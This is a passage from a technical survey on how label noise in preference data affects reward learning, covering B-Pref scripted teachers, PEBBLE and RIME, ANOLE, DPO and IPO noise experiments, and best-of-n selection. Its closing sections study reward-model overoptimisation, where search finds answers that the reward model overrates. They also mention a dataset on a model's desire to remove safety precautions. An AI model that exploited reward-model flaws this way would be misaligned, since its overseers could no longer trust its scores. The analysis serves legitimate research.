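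Real users must also understand what they are comparing. A simulated user can compare a tree with 40 leaves to one with 60 from the numbers alone, but a person has to imagine what the difference would be like in use. Showing one sample of each policy's behaviour isn't enough. Shao and colleagues compare a subway ride to the airport that always takes an hour with a drive that takes 40 minutes nine times out of ten and three hours otherwise. A single sample would usually miss the three-hour drive. They propose showing a few trajectories with their probabilities, which reproduces each policy's average scores exactly, but people are known to misjudge high and low probabilities.

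These assumptions also favour PASTEL over RDPS. PASTEL relies on the list of features being complete, whereas RDPS uses no features, so a missing one can't mislead it. Simulations with a complete list include the main benefit of fitting weights but not the main risk. PASTEL's lead over RDPS could therefore shrink or reverse with real users, even if they make mistakes as often as the simulated ones.

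## Simulations in which scripted teachers train an agent

In the previous simulations, the user compared finished policies. An agent that learns by trial and error instead uses a reward model to improve a single policy, and its behaviour supplies the clips for the next comparisons. A wrong label can therefore change which clips are compared later. Researchers mostly study this with scripted teachers, whose errors they can control.

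### How a wrong label affects later questions

Most of these tests use PEBBLE, a 2021 algorithm that refines the method of Christiano and colleagues. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *B-Pref*, describe it alongside PrefPPO, an updated version of the original method. PEBBLE keeps that method's loop of acting, comparing clips and refitting the reward model. Three details matter for wrong labels:

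1. *Exploration.* Before any questions, the agent practises with a reward for reaching unfamiliar situations, so that the first clips show varied behaviour.
2. *Questions.* The program draws pairs of clips from the agent's stored experience, typically 50 time steps long. Three reward models predict each answer, and the teacher gets the pairs on which they disagree most.
3. *Relabelling.* After each refit, the program recalculates the reward of every stored step, and the agent trains on these rewards until the next session.

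In a task where a two-legged figure learns to walk, a budget of 500 labels allows ten sessions of 50 labels each, spaced 20,000 time steps apart.

If one label in ten is wrong, the first session contains about five errors. The agent then spends 20,000 steps training on a partly wrong reward, and those steps supply clips for the second session. If the agent has learned to lunge forwards and fall, the teacher will compare many falls, which differ little in utility and reveal little about walking. Akrour and colleagues saw a similar spiral when their system underestimated the user.

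The wrong labels also stay in the dataset. The same pair almost never comes up twice, so only labels on similar clips can counteract them. Relabelling the agent's stored experience spreads an error through all of it, but also spreads the correction once later answers outweigh the error.

Small errors in the reward can add up, because the agent values an action by the sum of all later rewards, discounted by a factor γ per step. If the reward model is off by δ per step on average, the estimated value of a policy can be off by δ/(1 − γ), which is 100δ at PEBBLE's γ of 0.99. *RIME* (Cheng, Xiong and colleagues, 2024) gives a much smaller bound, δ/(1 − γδ), but the recursion in its proof leads to the larger one. *RIME* also reports that agents lost part of what they had learned during exploration when they switched to a reward model trained on noisy labels.

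### The B-Pref teachers

B-Pref is a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks and teachers on which researchers can compare algorithms. Its teachers all come from one program with adjustable faults. The program first adds up the true rewards r in each clip of H steps, with a factor μ that can give earlier steps less weight:

$$R = \sum_{t=1}^{H} \mu^{H-t}\, r_t$$

The teacher then chooses between the clips using the Bradley-Terry probability for their difference in R, and reverses its choice with probability η. It therefore labels the clip with the lower R as preferred with probability η + (1 − 2η)e, where e is the Bradley-Terry error rate for that difference.

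Two checks come before this calculation and can replace the answer with a skip or a tie. Each teacher except the Oracle has exactly one fault:

| Teacher | Behaviour | Setting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle | Always picks the clip with the larger total reward | β → ∞, μ = 1, η = 0 |
| Stochastic | Makes Bradley-Terry errors | β = 1 |
| Mistake | Reverses the Oracle's answer at random | η = 0.1 |
| Skip | Gives no answer if both totals are below a threshold | Adaptive threshold |
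| Equal | Declares a tie if the totals differ by less than a threshold | Adaptive threshold |
| Myopic | Gives more weight to the end of the clip | μ = 0.9 |

An appendix gives η = 0 for the Mistake teacher, which would make it identical to the Oracle and is presumably a misprint.

The threshold is a tenth of the current policy's average reward over the length of a clip, so it rises as the agent improves. If a walking agent earns 800 points over 1,000 steps, it averages 40 points per 50-step clip, and the Equal teacher labels two clips a tie when they differ by less than 4 points. The Myopic teacher gives about 65% of the weight to the last ten steps of a 50-step clip.

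The Stochastic teacher's β is fixed, so its accuracy changes during training. Early on, two clips might earn 5 and 4 points, and the teacher gets 27% of such pairs wrong. Later, two clips that differ by the same proportion might earn 40 and 32, and it gets only 0.03% wrong. Its errors on close pairs therefore occur largely on early questions.

### Results by teacher, and the 20% figure

Lee and colleagues tested PEBBLE and PrefPPO on two walking tasks (two-legged Walker and four-legged Quadruped) and two robot-arm tasks (Button Press and Sweep Into, in which the arm sweeps a ball into a hole). They ran each combination ten times. For the walking tasks, they divided the agent's true return by that of an agent trained on the true reward, and for the arm tasks they measured the success rate.

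PEBBLE did better than PrefPPO in most environments. Both performed fairly well with the Oracle, Equal and Skip teachers, but often poorly with Mistake and Stochastic. On Quadruped, the Equal and Skip teachers produced better agents than the Oracle, probably because the Oracle gives a full-strength label even when two clips differ by a hundredth of a point. Fitting that label pushes apart two scores that should be nearly equal.

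Lee and colleagues show PEBBLE's results for each teacher in charts, and their text gives no percentage for lost performance, including the often repeated figure of a 20% loss when 10% of labels are wrong.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Sample-Efficient Preference-based Reinforcement Learning with Dynamics Aware Rewards*, repeated the tests and printed the numbers. They added Cheetah, a running task. Their score averages the agent's performance over the whole of training, relative to an agent with the true reward, so it also reflects how quickly the agent learns. These are their results for PEBBLE:

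| Task | Labels | Oracle | Mistake | Stochastic | Myopic | Loss from Oracle to Mistake |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker | 500 | 0.74 | 0.61 | 0.69 | 0.67 | 18% |
| Walker | 1,000 | 0.85 | 0.76 | 0.81 | 0.79 | 11% |
| Cheetah | 500 | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 0.79 | 2% |
| Cheetah | 1,000 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.82 | 0.87 | 6% |
| Button Press | 2,500 | 0.37 | 0.21 | 0.34 | 0.40 | 43% |
| Button Press | 5,000 | 0.48 | 0.31 | 0.52 | 0.59 | 35% |
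| Sweep Into | 10,000 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.51 | 0.47 | 21% |
| Sweep Into | 20,000 | 0.53 | 0.26 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 51% |

The loss is about 20% for Walker with 500 labels, but smaller for Cheetah and larger for Button Press, so 20% does not describe PEBBLE in general. The individual losses are also uncertain. Scores varied between runs with a standard deviation of around 0.2, so with ten runs per cell, the difference between two cells has a standard error of about 0.08. That is too large to establish any of the losses on Walker or Cheetah. The loss on Sweep Into with 20,000 labels is more than three times this standard error, and just under three times the one calculated from that task's own figures.

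With very few labels, errors hardly matter because the agent learns little even from correct labels. On Walker with 50 labels, PEBBLE scored 0.21 with the Oracle teacher and 0.22 with the Mistake teacher.

### Filtering suspicious labels

Later researchers have used B-Pref's 2021 results with wrong labels as a baseline. Lee and colleagues had already tried *label smoothing*, which trains the reward model towards a 95% probability, instead of 100%, that the chosen clip is preferred, and found little benefit. Cheng and colleagues instead designed RIME to identify the wrong labels.

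It relies on the penalty that the reward model pays for each label, the negative logarithm of the probability that it gave to the recorded answer. Suppose this penalty is at most ρ for every correct label. The model then gives each correct answer a probability of at least e^{−ρ}, and the reversed answer at most 1 − e^{−ρ}. A reversed label therefore has a penalty of at least

$$-\ln\left(1-e^{-\rho}\right) \approx -\ln\rho + \frac{\rho}{2}$$

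When ρ = 0.1, correct labels have a penalty of at most 0.1 and reversed labels have a penalty of at least 2.35, so a threshold between these values separates them perfectly. Perfect separation is no longer guaranteed once ρ exceeds ln 2, or about 0.69, because some correct labels can then have a higher penalty than some reversed ones. The guarantee therefore requires a model that already predicts every correct label with a probability above one half.

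In practice, RIME sets ρ to the largest penalty among the labels it kept last time, then adds a margin for uncertainty that shrinks during training. It keeps labels whose penalty is below the resulting threshold, reverses those the model gives a probability below 1 in 1,000, and leaves out the rest for that round.

This filtering risks circularity because the model that judges the labels also learned from them. In runs with 30% errors, the penalty threshold settled at 0.97 on Walker and 0.71 on Button Press, which correspond to probabilities of 38% and 49%. On Button Press, the filter therefore eventually kept almost only the labels the model already agreed with. If the model starts out wrong, such a filter can discard the labels that would correct it.

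Cheng and colleagues reduce this risk with a *warm start*. During exploration, they train the reward model to imitate the reward for unfamiliar situations, so it doesn't begin from random values and the agent loses less of what it has learned.

They tested RIME with a Mistake teacher at several flip rates. In their main comparison, flip rates of 20% or more came with at least twice as many labels, which hides part of the harm. A separate test with five runs per cell held the number of labels constant. The column without errors comes from another set of five runs, apparently with the same budgets:

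| Task (labels) | Method | No errors | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Walker, return (500) | PEBBLE | 877 | 749 | 490 | 230 |
| | RIME | 959 | 909 | 806 | 493 |
| Quadruped, return (2,000) | PEBBLE | 620 | 292 | 171 | 125 |
| | RIME | 678 | 484 | 400 | 117 |
| Button Press, success (10,000) | PEBBLE | 100% | 93% | 22% | 18% |
| | RIME | 100% | 100% | 92% | 39% |
| Hammer, success (20,000) | PEBBLE | 37% | 37% | 20% | 16% |
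| | RIME | 56% | 47% | 41% | 2% |

RIME did better than PEBBLE on every task at flip rates of 10% and 20%. At 30%, it was no better on Quadruped and worse on Hammer, where the arm drives a screw into a wall, though the Hammer results vary too much between runs to support a firm conclusion.

These results can be compared with the theory of random flips, in which the number of labels needed grows with the error rate η as 1/(1 − 2η)². Going from 10% to 20% errors should require 1.8 times as many labels, so doubling them should more than compensate. It nearly compensated for RIME, which with 20% errors and twice the labels scored 894 on Walker, 477 on Quadruped and 93% on Button Press, close to its results with 10% errors and the original number of labels. Under the same conditions, PEBBLE scored only 656, 212 and 26%, far below its own results with 10% errors.

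The formula measures how much information the labels contain, and PEBBLE evidently fails to extract it. Cheng and colleagues cite research showing that neural networks first learn general patterns and later memorise individual wrong labels. Once a reward model memorises a wrong label, the neighbouring labels no longer correct the error. Training then causes further harm, because the agent goes on to collect behaviour that the wrong reward favours.

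Even RIME gained little from extra labels on Walker with 40% errors, where raising the number of labels from 1,000 to 10,000 increased its return only from 498 to 555. At a flip rate of 50%, the labels contain no information, but RIME with 10,000 of them still scored 217, presumably because the agent learns something from exploration alone. PEBBLE scored 230 with 30% errors, only slightly higher than RIME with uninformative labels.

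In tests that removed parts of RIME, its warm start and filter worked best together. On Button Press with 30% errors and 20,000 labels, the warm start alone raised the success rate from 22% to 26%, the filter alone raised it to 65%, and both together raised it to 80%. On Walker with 30% errors and 1,000 labels, the parts scored only 483 and 457 alone, compared with 431 for PEBBLE, but 741 together. With few labels, the filter needs a reasonable model to start from.

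Some methods that need fewer labels do worse when labels are wrong. SURF, for example, extends PEBBLE by treating the reward model's own confident predictions as extra labels, which adds the model's mistakes to the training data along with what it has learned correctly. Metcalf and colleagues found that SURF beat PEBBLE on Walker by 0.47 to 0.21 with 50 perfect labels. Across the five flip rates that Cheng and colleagues tested, SURF's return on Walker averaged 211, compared with PEBBLE's 692.

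### Ten questions for an agent that already knows the possible tasks

An agent needs far fewer answers if it has already learned a family of tasks and only has to identify which one the user wants. *Efficient Meta Reinforcement Learning for Preference-based Fast Adaptation* (Ren, Liu and colleagues, 2022) presents a method of this kind, called ANOLE. It first trains a simulated robot on many related tasks with known rewards, such as running in different directions. A short list of numbers, the *task embedding*, specifies which task the policy should perform. A second network predicts, for any embedding, which of two clips a user who wants that task would prefer.

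To serve a new user, ANOLE draws 18 candidate embeddings, asks ten questions and picks the candidate that contradicts the fewest answers. Escamocher and colleagues use the same principle of counting contradictions. ANOLE differs in how it chooses the questions, for which it borrows a measure from the theory of guessing games with lies. If k of K questions are over, c is the number of answers that a candidate contradicts, and the user makes at most E errors in total, the candidate's *Berlekamp volume* is

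$$V = \sum_{\ell=0}^{E-c}\binom{K-k}{\ell}$$

A candidate's volume is the number of ways the remaining answers could still turn out if that candidate is the right one. With K = 10 and E = 2, each candidate starts with a volume of 1 + 10 + 45 = 56. After one question, the volume is 46 if the candidate agrees with the answer and 10 if it contradicts it. These two values always add up to the previous volume, so each answer removes some of the total, and ANOLE selects the question that splits the total most evenly.

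Ren and colleagues compared ANOLE with a greedy search that, when choosing questions, ignores every candidate that an answer has contradicted. On six tasks with error-free answers, the two performed equally well. At a flip rate of 20%, ANOLE lost some performance and the greedy search lost much more, and the gap was wider at 30%. At 20%, ten answers contain more than two errors about 32% of the time, so ANOLE often faced more errors than it assumes.

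They also tried two other noise regimes. In the Boltzmann regime, ANOLE, the greedy search and random questions did about equally well. The clips usually differed so clearly that errors were rare, so this regime was nearly noise-free.

In the third regime, the teacher answers the first 20% of questions (two of ten) wrongly and the rest correctly. Ren and colleagues designed it to mislead search methods, whose first questions are usually the most informative. They plot the results but don't discuss them. These two errors matter more than two at random points because, under the formula, they leave the true candidate with a volume of 1 and a candidate that agreed with both wrong answers with a volume of 37. ANOLE therefore chooses its next questions mainly to distinguish between wrong candidates. The true candidate can still be selected, because eight correct answers follow and the final selection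 depends only on contradictions.

ANOLE also had a small trial with human answers. For each question, the person answering saw the paths from two clips on a flat map, with an arrow showing the assigned direction, and chose the better one. Each of three tasks had 20 runs of ten questions. The average error rate was 6.2%, and the results were better than with simulated answers that had a 20% error rate. The average return was 1,734 for a two-legged runner told to go forwards or backwards, 931 for a four-legged robot with the same choice, and 645 for that robot when it could be assigned any direction on the plane. At an error rate of 6.2%, more than two of ten answers would be wrong only about 2% of the time if errors were independent.

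The arrow made these questions easy, and the person judged by an assigned goal rather than their own preference. When students judged attempted backflips in a test by Cheng and colleagues, nearly 40% of the labels disagreed with an expert's reward function, so an error rate measured on one task is a poor guide to the error rate on another.

### Whether equal error rates do equal harm

The same 10% flip rate barely reduced PEBBLE's performance on Cheetah but roughly halved it on Quadruped. The harm also depends on the reward model. Metcalf and colleagues train part of theirs to predict what will happen next in the environment, which needs no labels. On Walker with 500 labels, one version of their method scored 0.81 with the Mistake teacher, more than PEBBLE's 0.74 with the Oracle. *Hindsight PRIORs for Reward Learning from Human Preferences* (2024) reports a similar result for a method that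 estimates which moments in a clip mattered most. On a task where a robot arm opens a window, this method did better with 20% wrong labels than PEBBLE did with none.

Errors on close pairs should do less harm than flips, since they confuse behaviours of similar utility. The arm task results fit this expectation. With 20,000 labels on Sweep Into, PEBBLE scored 0.53 with the Oracle, 0.47 with the Stochastic teacher and 0.26 with the Mistake teacher. But the Stochastic teacher did more harm on Cheetah with 500 labels, where the score was 0.71 with the Stochastic teacher and 0.84 with the Mistake teacher.

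These comparisons don't settle the question, because neither Lee and colleagues nor Metcalf and colleagues report how many of the Stochastic teacher's labels were wrong. The number probably differs a lot between tasks. Rewards run up to 10 per step in the arm tasks and up to 1 in the walking tasks, so the same β = 1 produces far fewer errors for the arm. A fair test would adjust β for each task until 10% of the Stochastic teacher's labels were also wrong.

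A teacher's error rate also depends on which pairs the agent asks about. Lee and colleagues found that when PEBBLE asks about pairs on which its models are uncertain, the Equal teacher declares more ties than under other ways of choosing pairs, yet the agent learns better. Uncertain pairs are therefore often close in reward. A Bradley-Terry teacher will make more mistakes on them than on random pairs, and an engineer who measures a person's accuracy on random pairs will overestimate that person's accuracy on the pairs the agent asks about.

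Early errors may do more harm than late ones because they affect all the behaviour that the agent collects afterwards. The benefit of RIME's warm start is consistent with this explanation, but no experiment here tested this directly by giving PEBBLE the same number of errors early in one run and late in another.

The scores also can't be combined across studies, because Lee and colleagues measure performance at the end of training, Metcalf and colleagues average it over the whole of training, and Cheng and colleagues report raw returns. ANOLE was already trained with known rewards and chooses among 18 candidates after ten questions, so its tolerance of 20% errors can't be compared with that of an agent learning to walk from 500 labels.

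These tests hardly cover systematic error. The Myopic teacher is the only one in B-Pref with a consistent bias, and it did limited harm to PEBBLE. PEBBLE's score on Walker fell from 0.74 to 0.67 with 500 labels, and its score on Button Press did not fall. In steady walking or running, the last ten steps of a clip look much like the first forty, so a teacher who watches only the end still usually picks the better clip. A harder test would use a task in which an early mistake outweighs a good finish, or a teacher who consistently prefers behaviour that only looks good.

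## Experiments that add wrong labels to language-model training

Most language models learn from preference labels that people or other models gave in advance to a fixed set of answers. A wrong label therefore can't change which answers are compared later, unlike in training an agent to walk, where it can affect later comparisons. To measure the harm from wrong labels, researchers reverse a known share of the labels, retrain the model and compare the results.

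### From preference pairs to a win rate

Training starts from a model that already follows instructions, usually because it has learned to imitate good answers. Engineers can then train it against a reward model, with a penalty of λ times its divergence from the starting model, or use DPO, which treats

$$r(y) = \lambda \ln\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

as the reward of answer y, where π(y) and π₀(y) are the probabilities that the trained policy and the starting model give to it. Training then maximises the Bradley-Terry probability of the labels under these rewards. In effect, it makes preferred answers more probable relative to rejected ones.

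In *Unbiased Alignment for Large Language Models with Noisy Preferences*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) derive how random label flips affect the fitted reward gap, and their result applies to both routes. If one answer would always win without flips, and a share η of the labels is flipped, the gap settles at ln((1 − η)/η), which is about 2.2 when 10% are flipped. At that point, each correct label widens the gap with a gradient of size 0.1 and each flipped label narrows it with a gradient of size 0.9, so nine correct labels balance one flipped label.

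This balance depends on having many labels on similar pairs. Real datasets mostly have one label per pair, and a large model can memorise it even if the label is wrong.

Researchers usually judge the resulting policy by its *win rate*, the share of test prompts on which a judge prefers its answer to a reference model's. The judge is often a large reward model or another language model. If the reference is the starting model, a win rate of 50% means training produced no improvement by this measure. A win rate doesn't measure how much better the answers are, and it can't be compared between studies that use different reference models.

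### The curve from 5% to 50% wrong labels

Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, measured how alignment performance changes across the range of noise rates on two tasks, summarising Reddit posts and replying helpfully in a dialogue. They trained a policy with 770 million parameters. A reward model with 11 billion parameters stood in for the true utilities, so they knew which labels were wrong.

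The researchers sampled eight answers to each prompt from the starting model, paired them at random, and labelled the pairs with one of three kinds of error: random flips, Bradley-Terry errors, or normally distributed errors added to each answer's reward, as in Thurstone's model. They adjusted each kind until the share of wrong labels reached a target between 5% and 50%, then trained the policy with DPO and measured its win rate against the starting model.

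Their most quoted finding is that 10 points more noise can lower the win rate by 30 points. That large a drop occurs only above 40% wrong labels, where 10 points more noise reduced the win rate by 20 to 30 points. The same increase reduced it by less than 10 points when under 30% of the labels were wrong. Training still helped at 45% wrong labels, with a win rate above 50%, but at 50% wrong labels it made the policy worse than the starting model.

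The theory of random flips predicts this shape, because equal steps in the flip rate don't remove equal amounts of information:

| Flip rate | Fitted gap when one answer is always better | Value of each label compared with a correct one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.2 | 64% |
| 20% | 1.4 | 36% |
| 30% | 0.8 | 16% |
| 40% | 0.4 | 4% |
| 45% | 0.2 | 1% |
| 50% | 0 | 0% |

The last column shows (1 − 2η)², the fraction of the effective number of labels that remains after flips. If quality grows slowly with the number of labels, as Aouad and colleagues found for reward models, a policy can still perform fairly well after flips remove most of the information in its training labels. Raising the flip rate from 40% to 50% removes the remaining information.

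Gao and colleagues found no significant difference between the three kinds of error at the same noise rate, and concluded that the rate matters rather than the kind. This is surprising, since errors on close pairs should do less harm than errors on clear ones. But their experiment was unlikely to detect a difference. The kinds differ most at low noise rates, where none of them did much damage. At high rates, Bradley-Terry errors are spread over nearly all pairs, much like random flips. On the summarisation task, Bradley-Terry errors reached 45% only at a temperature of 8, where a pair with a gap of 4 still gets the wrong label 38% of the time.

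Raising λ, which keeps the policy closer to the starting model, did not generally reduce the harm and sometimes increased it. Discarding the least certain pairs helped, except when the errors were random flips.

### Whether later experiments find the same drop

Later results match the gently sloping part of the curve. Wang and colleagues report four series of runs with plain DPO. The trained models' win rates against the starting model were 72–85% with unaltered labels, 65–80% with 20% of labels flipped, and 55–70% with 40% flipped. On average, each 10-point increase in the flip rate lowered the win rate by 3.5 points up to a flip rate of 20%, and by 5 points between 20% and 40%.

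These losses look small partly because a policy only as good as the starting model would still have a win rate of 50%. The policy lost about four fifths of its lead over the starting model in the series that fell from 73.9% to 54.5%, and less than half in the series that fell from 85.4% to 69.8%.

*Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization* (Luo, Kesireddy and Vallepu, 2026) compared policies trained on partly flipped labels with a policy trained with DPO on the unaltered labels, so a win rate of 50% means that the flips did no harm. Policies trained with 10% of labels flipped won 45.9% of comparisons, and those trained with 30% flipped won 34.5%. This too is a loss of 4 to 6 points for every 10 points of noise. *CompassDPO* (2026) tested flip rates of up to 30% on a safety dataset. Every method got worse, and plain DPO was highly sensitive to the flips.

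None of these three studies tests noise above 40%, so they neither confirm nor contradict the steep drop. Their reported noise rates may also understate the share of wrong labels, because if people gave the original labels, some were already wrong. If 25% were wrong at the start, reversing a random 20% of all labels brings the total to 35%, and reversing 40% brings it to 45%. The curve of Gao and colleagues has no such hidden noise, because the reward model that defines the true utilities is also used to score the results. But zero noise there means full agreement with that reward model, which was fitted to human labels.

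### Why some datasets tolerate more noise

The point where the curve turns down depends on how easily the model can tell good answers from bad ones. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) analyses a model that must choose between two fixed responses to a statement. The model represents each statement as a list of numbers, which can be pictured as a point on a sphere. The statements cluster around two different directions, according to which response is correct.

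Training moves a boundary between the clusters. Random flips pull on it from both sides and mostly cancel, so if the clusters are tight and far apart, a slightly misplaced boundary still separates them. Im and Li prove that the error on new statements then stays close to zero until the flip rate η comes near one half. The number of labels N needed for this guarantee grows at least as fast as

$$\frac{1}{\gamma^2(1-2\eta)^2}$$

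apart from logarithmic factors, where γ measures how tightly the clusters are packed. The noise factor is the same as for a majority vote over two policies. As η approaches one half, accuracy falls roughly in a straight line towards 50%.

This result covers a limited number of training steps, before the model has had time to memorise its labels. It applies to DPO and to related losses such as IPO, which pulls each reward gap towards a fixed target instead of widening it without limit.

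Im and Li tested the prediction by training Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters on statements about a model's own dispositions, with 0 to 50% of the labels flipped. As more labels were flipped, accuracy stayed high longer for statements about willingness to make acausal trades, which the models separated well, than for the less well separated statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The 8-billion-parameter model already trained to follow instructions separated the statements best and tolerated the most noise. Separation depends on the model as well as the data, so the amount of label noise that training tolerates can also differ between models.

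*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) seems to find the opposite. Accuracy fell more sharply on the one of its two datasets with the larger gap between chosen and rejected answers. This may be partly because models started with higher accuracy on that dataset and so had further to fall. The noise also differs, because in this study the chance of a flip depends on the example. If flips are concentrated in answers with a particular feature, such as length, more than half of the labels on those answers can be wrong even when the overall flip rate is moderate. The errors then no longer cancel, and the boundary moves to the wrong place however well the clusters are separated.

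### Comparing losses on imperfect labels

The training loss might also change how much noise a policy tolerates. Galatolo and Beloucif (2026), in *Low-Resource Preference Adaptation of LLMs via Activation-Based Label Propagation*, compared four losses on labels whose errors came from a classifier's mistakes rather than deliberate injection. They trained a simple classifier on 500 labelled pairs, using a language model's internal activations as input, and had it label up to 50,000 more. On one dataset of dialogues, its labels matched the original labels only 57% to 62% of the time, a noise rate of about 40%.

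They then trained models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters on these labels. DPO on these labels beat the starting model but did clearly worse than DPO on the 50,000 original labels. When the researchers reduced the number of original labels, the two performed equally well at somewhere between 1,000 and 2,500 original labels.

The formula for random flips gives nearly the same answer. When the classifier's labels agree with the original ones 57% to 62% of the time, each is worth (1 − 2η)², or 2% to 6%, of an original label, so 50,000 of them should be worth between 1,000 and 2,900 original labels. Some of this match must be luck, because the formula treats the original labels as correct and the classifier's errors as random, while a classifier tends to make the same mistake on similar answers.

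Galatolo and Beloucif conclude that IPO tolerates noisy labels best and DPO worst. A plausible reason is that, with one label per pair, DPO can keep widening the gap between the two responses when the label is wrong, while IPO stops once the gap reaches its target. In their experiments, IPO did about as well with the classifier's labels as with the original ones, and sometimes better.

The comparison with random labels casts doubt on this conclusion. On the two other datasets, IPO did better with completely random labels than with the classifier's labels for all five models. With DPO, the classifier's labels did better in nine of the ten cases. IPO was probably training badly in these runs, so better labels had little chance to help. Doing better with labels that carry no information is not a useful kind of noise tolerance. Im and Li found similar trends for DPO and IPO as they raised the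 flip rate, which doesn't support a large difference between the two.

### When accuracy rises and win rates fall

Im and Li measured *test accuracy*, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model gives the preferred answer the higher reward. Test accuracy is easier to measure than a win rate, but one can rise while the other falls.

*Adaptive Margin RLHF via Preference over Preferences* (Chittepu, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) uses labels that mark which of two preferences is stronger. For example, the preference for a correct answer over a dangerous one is stronger than the preference for a tidy answer over a slightly untidy one. The paper's version of DPO trains the model to have a larger reward gap for the stronger preference than for the weaker one.

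They chose the comparisons in two ways. The *iterative* variant gives every preference the same number of turns as the stronger one, so slight preferences get as much training as clear ones. The *random* variant draws preferences at random, so clear ones take the stronger role more often. These are the results for a model with 3 billion parameters, before any added noise:

| Method | Test accuracy | Win rate against plain DPO |
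|---|---|---|
| Plain DPO | 71.2% | (reference) |
| Random variant | 71.1% | 62.4% |
| Iterative variant | 80.0% | 57.8% |

The iterative variant's accuracy gain came from slight preferences, and its accuracy on clear ones fell. Chittepu and colleagues then reversed 10%, 30% and 50% of the strength labels. The iterative variant's test accuracy rose slightly, but its win rate fell. They suggest that the noise kept this variant from overfitting to slight preferences. Both measures fell for the random variant.

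A reversed strength label is less harmful than an ordinary wrong label. It causes training to emphasise the wrong pair, but the model still learns which answer in each pair is better. This is why accuracy could hold up even when half of the strength labels were wrong, and it is no reason to expect the same with ordinary wrong labels.

In another test, Chittepu and colleagues made errors most likely when two preferences were similar in strength, and raised the temperature from 1 to 16, which makes errors more frequent. The iterative variant's accuracy rose from 80.6% to 84.3%, and its win rate stayed between 54% and 56%. The random variant's win rate rose from 56% to 59%. They take this as evidence of robustness, but the random variant's win rate was 62.4% without added noise, so noise may already have reduced performance at a temperature of 1. At a temperature of 16, a label comparing two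 preferences that differ in strength by 2 points is right only 53% of the time. If such labels work as well as those at a temperature of 1, the strength labels probably contributed little at either setting.

Accuracy and win rate also diverged without any noise. When the researchers trained plain DPO and three simpler variants for a second pass over the data, test accuracy fell for all four, but win rate rose for two of the three variants for which they report it.

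One cause is that accuracy gives every pair the same weight. Suppose a test set has 80 close pairs with a utility gap of 0.2 and 20 clear pairs with a gap of 3. Model A is right on 80% of the close pairs and 60% of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 76%. Model B is right on 60% of the close pairs and 95% of the clear ones, for an accuracy of 67%. If each model picks one answer from every pair, A's average selection loss is 0.27 and B's is 0.09.

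A win rate also gives every prompt the same weight, so that can be only part of the explanation. The other part is that test accuracy measures how well the model ranks answers in the dataset, whereas a win rate measures the answers the trained policy writes. DPO controls only the difference between two rewards. Training can make the preferred answer half as probable and the rejected one a tenth as probable, and the loss still improves because the ratio between them has grown fivefold. The lost probability goes to other, unlabeled answers, so a model can rank the test pairs well and still write worse answers.

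Errors in the test labels also make models harder to compare. If 25% of the labels are wrong at random, a model with a true accuracy of 80% appears to have 65%, and a 10-point difference between two models shrinks to 5 points.

### Taking the best of many answers

The effect of a reward model's errors also depends on how hard the engineer searches for a high score. The simplest search is best-of-n selection, which keeps the highest-scoring of n answers. An answer can score highly because it is good or because the reward model overrates it, and the top scorer among many has usually benefited from both. As n grows, the winning answer's score therefore exceeds its true utility by a wider margin.

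Suppose the true utilities of a policy's answers follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The second and third columns of the table show the average result when the reward model adds an independent error with the same distribution. In the last two columns, the reward model scores 99% of answers at their true utility, but the other 1% have a flaw that lowers their utility to −2 and raises their score to 5.

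| Answers sampled | Random errors: score | Random errors: true utility | Rare flaw: score | Rare flaw: true utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 0.1 | 0.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 0.7 | 1.2 | 0.9 |
| 16 | 2.5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 1.2 |
| 64 | 3.3 | 1.7 | 3.6 | 0.3 |
| 500 | 4.3 | 2.1 | 5.0 | −2.0 |

With random errors, half of the winning score is error regardless of the number of answers sampled (n). Sampling more answers still raises true utility, but not to the 3.0 that a perfect reward model would reach at n = 500. With the rare flaw, true utility peaks and then collapses as n grows, while the score keeps rising, a pattern called overoptimisation. The flaw hardly matters at n = 4, because only 4% of sets contain a flawed answer, but 99% do at n = 500.

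Random flips can create such flaws because they cancel out only where there are enough labels. If an unusual kind of answer appears in eight comparisons and should lose them all, its chance of winning most of them is 0.04% with 10% flips and 5.8% with 30% flips. If it appears in just one comparison, the chance of a wrong result is the flip rate itself, and no other label keeps the reward model from giving it a very high score. A large dataset contains many unusual kinds of answer, and a search through 500 answers is good at finding the overrated ones.

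Training a policy against a reward model also favors high-scoring answers, by making them more probable. Two early simulations, *AlpacaFarm* (Dubois, Li and colleagues, 2023) and *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste and colleagues, 2023), added label noise to study this problem.

Sun, Shen and Ton (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Modeling in Preference-Based Large Language Model Alignment*, conducted a much larger test, with more than 12,000 runs across six language models and two datasets. They used an existing reward model's scores as the true utilities. In the noise experiments, they drew 40,000 labels from the Bradley-Terry model, with error rates ranging from 38% at β = 0.5 to 5% at β = 10. They trained small reward models on these labels, used each one to select the best of 500 answers, and measured the true utility of the selected answers.

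Sun and colleagues compared reward models fitted by the Bradley-Terry formula with *classifiers*, which learn from each answer separately whether it won or lost its comparison. The Bradley-Terry models did better when fewer than 10% of the labels were wrong, but the classifiers lost less utility as the error rate rose. The Bradley-Terry formula can therefore be the worse choice even when it describes the labeller's errors exactly. Sun and colleagues note that best-of-n needs only the correct order of the answers, so a reward model can still select good answers when its preference probabilities are wrong.

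These noise experiments kept n at 500, so they can't show whether a longer search turns a gain into a loss. They also used only Bradley-Terry errors, as did the longer searches by Aouad and colleagues. These errors rarely reverse a clear comparison, so they are unlikely to give a very bad answer a high score. Random flips would test overoptimisation more severely.

Sun and colleagues also made Bradley-Terry errors rarer by having the simulated labeller compare answers to different prompts. Two answers to the same prompt are often about equally good, so a labeller often picks the wrong one. With different prompts, the gaps in quality were larger and the reward models improved, most of all where answers to the same prompt were alike. A program with known utilities can make such comparisons easily, but a person comparing summaries of two different posts has to judge unrelated texts and may make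 more mistakes than the Bradley-Terry formula predicts from the gap.

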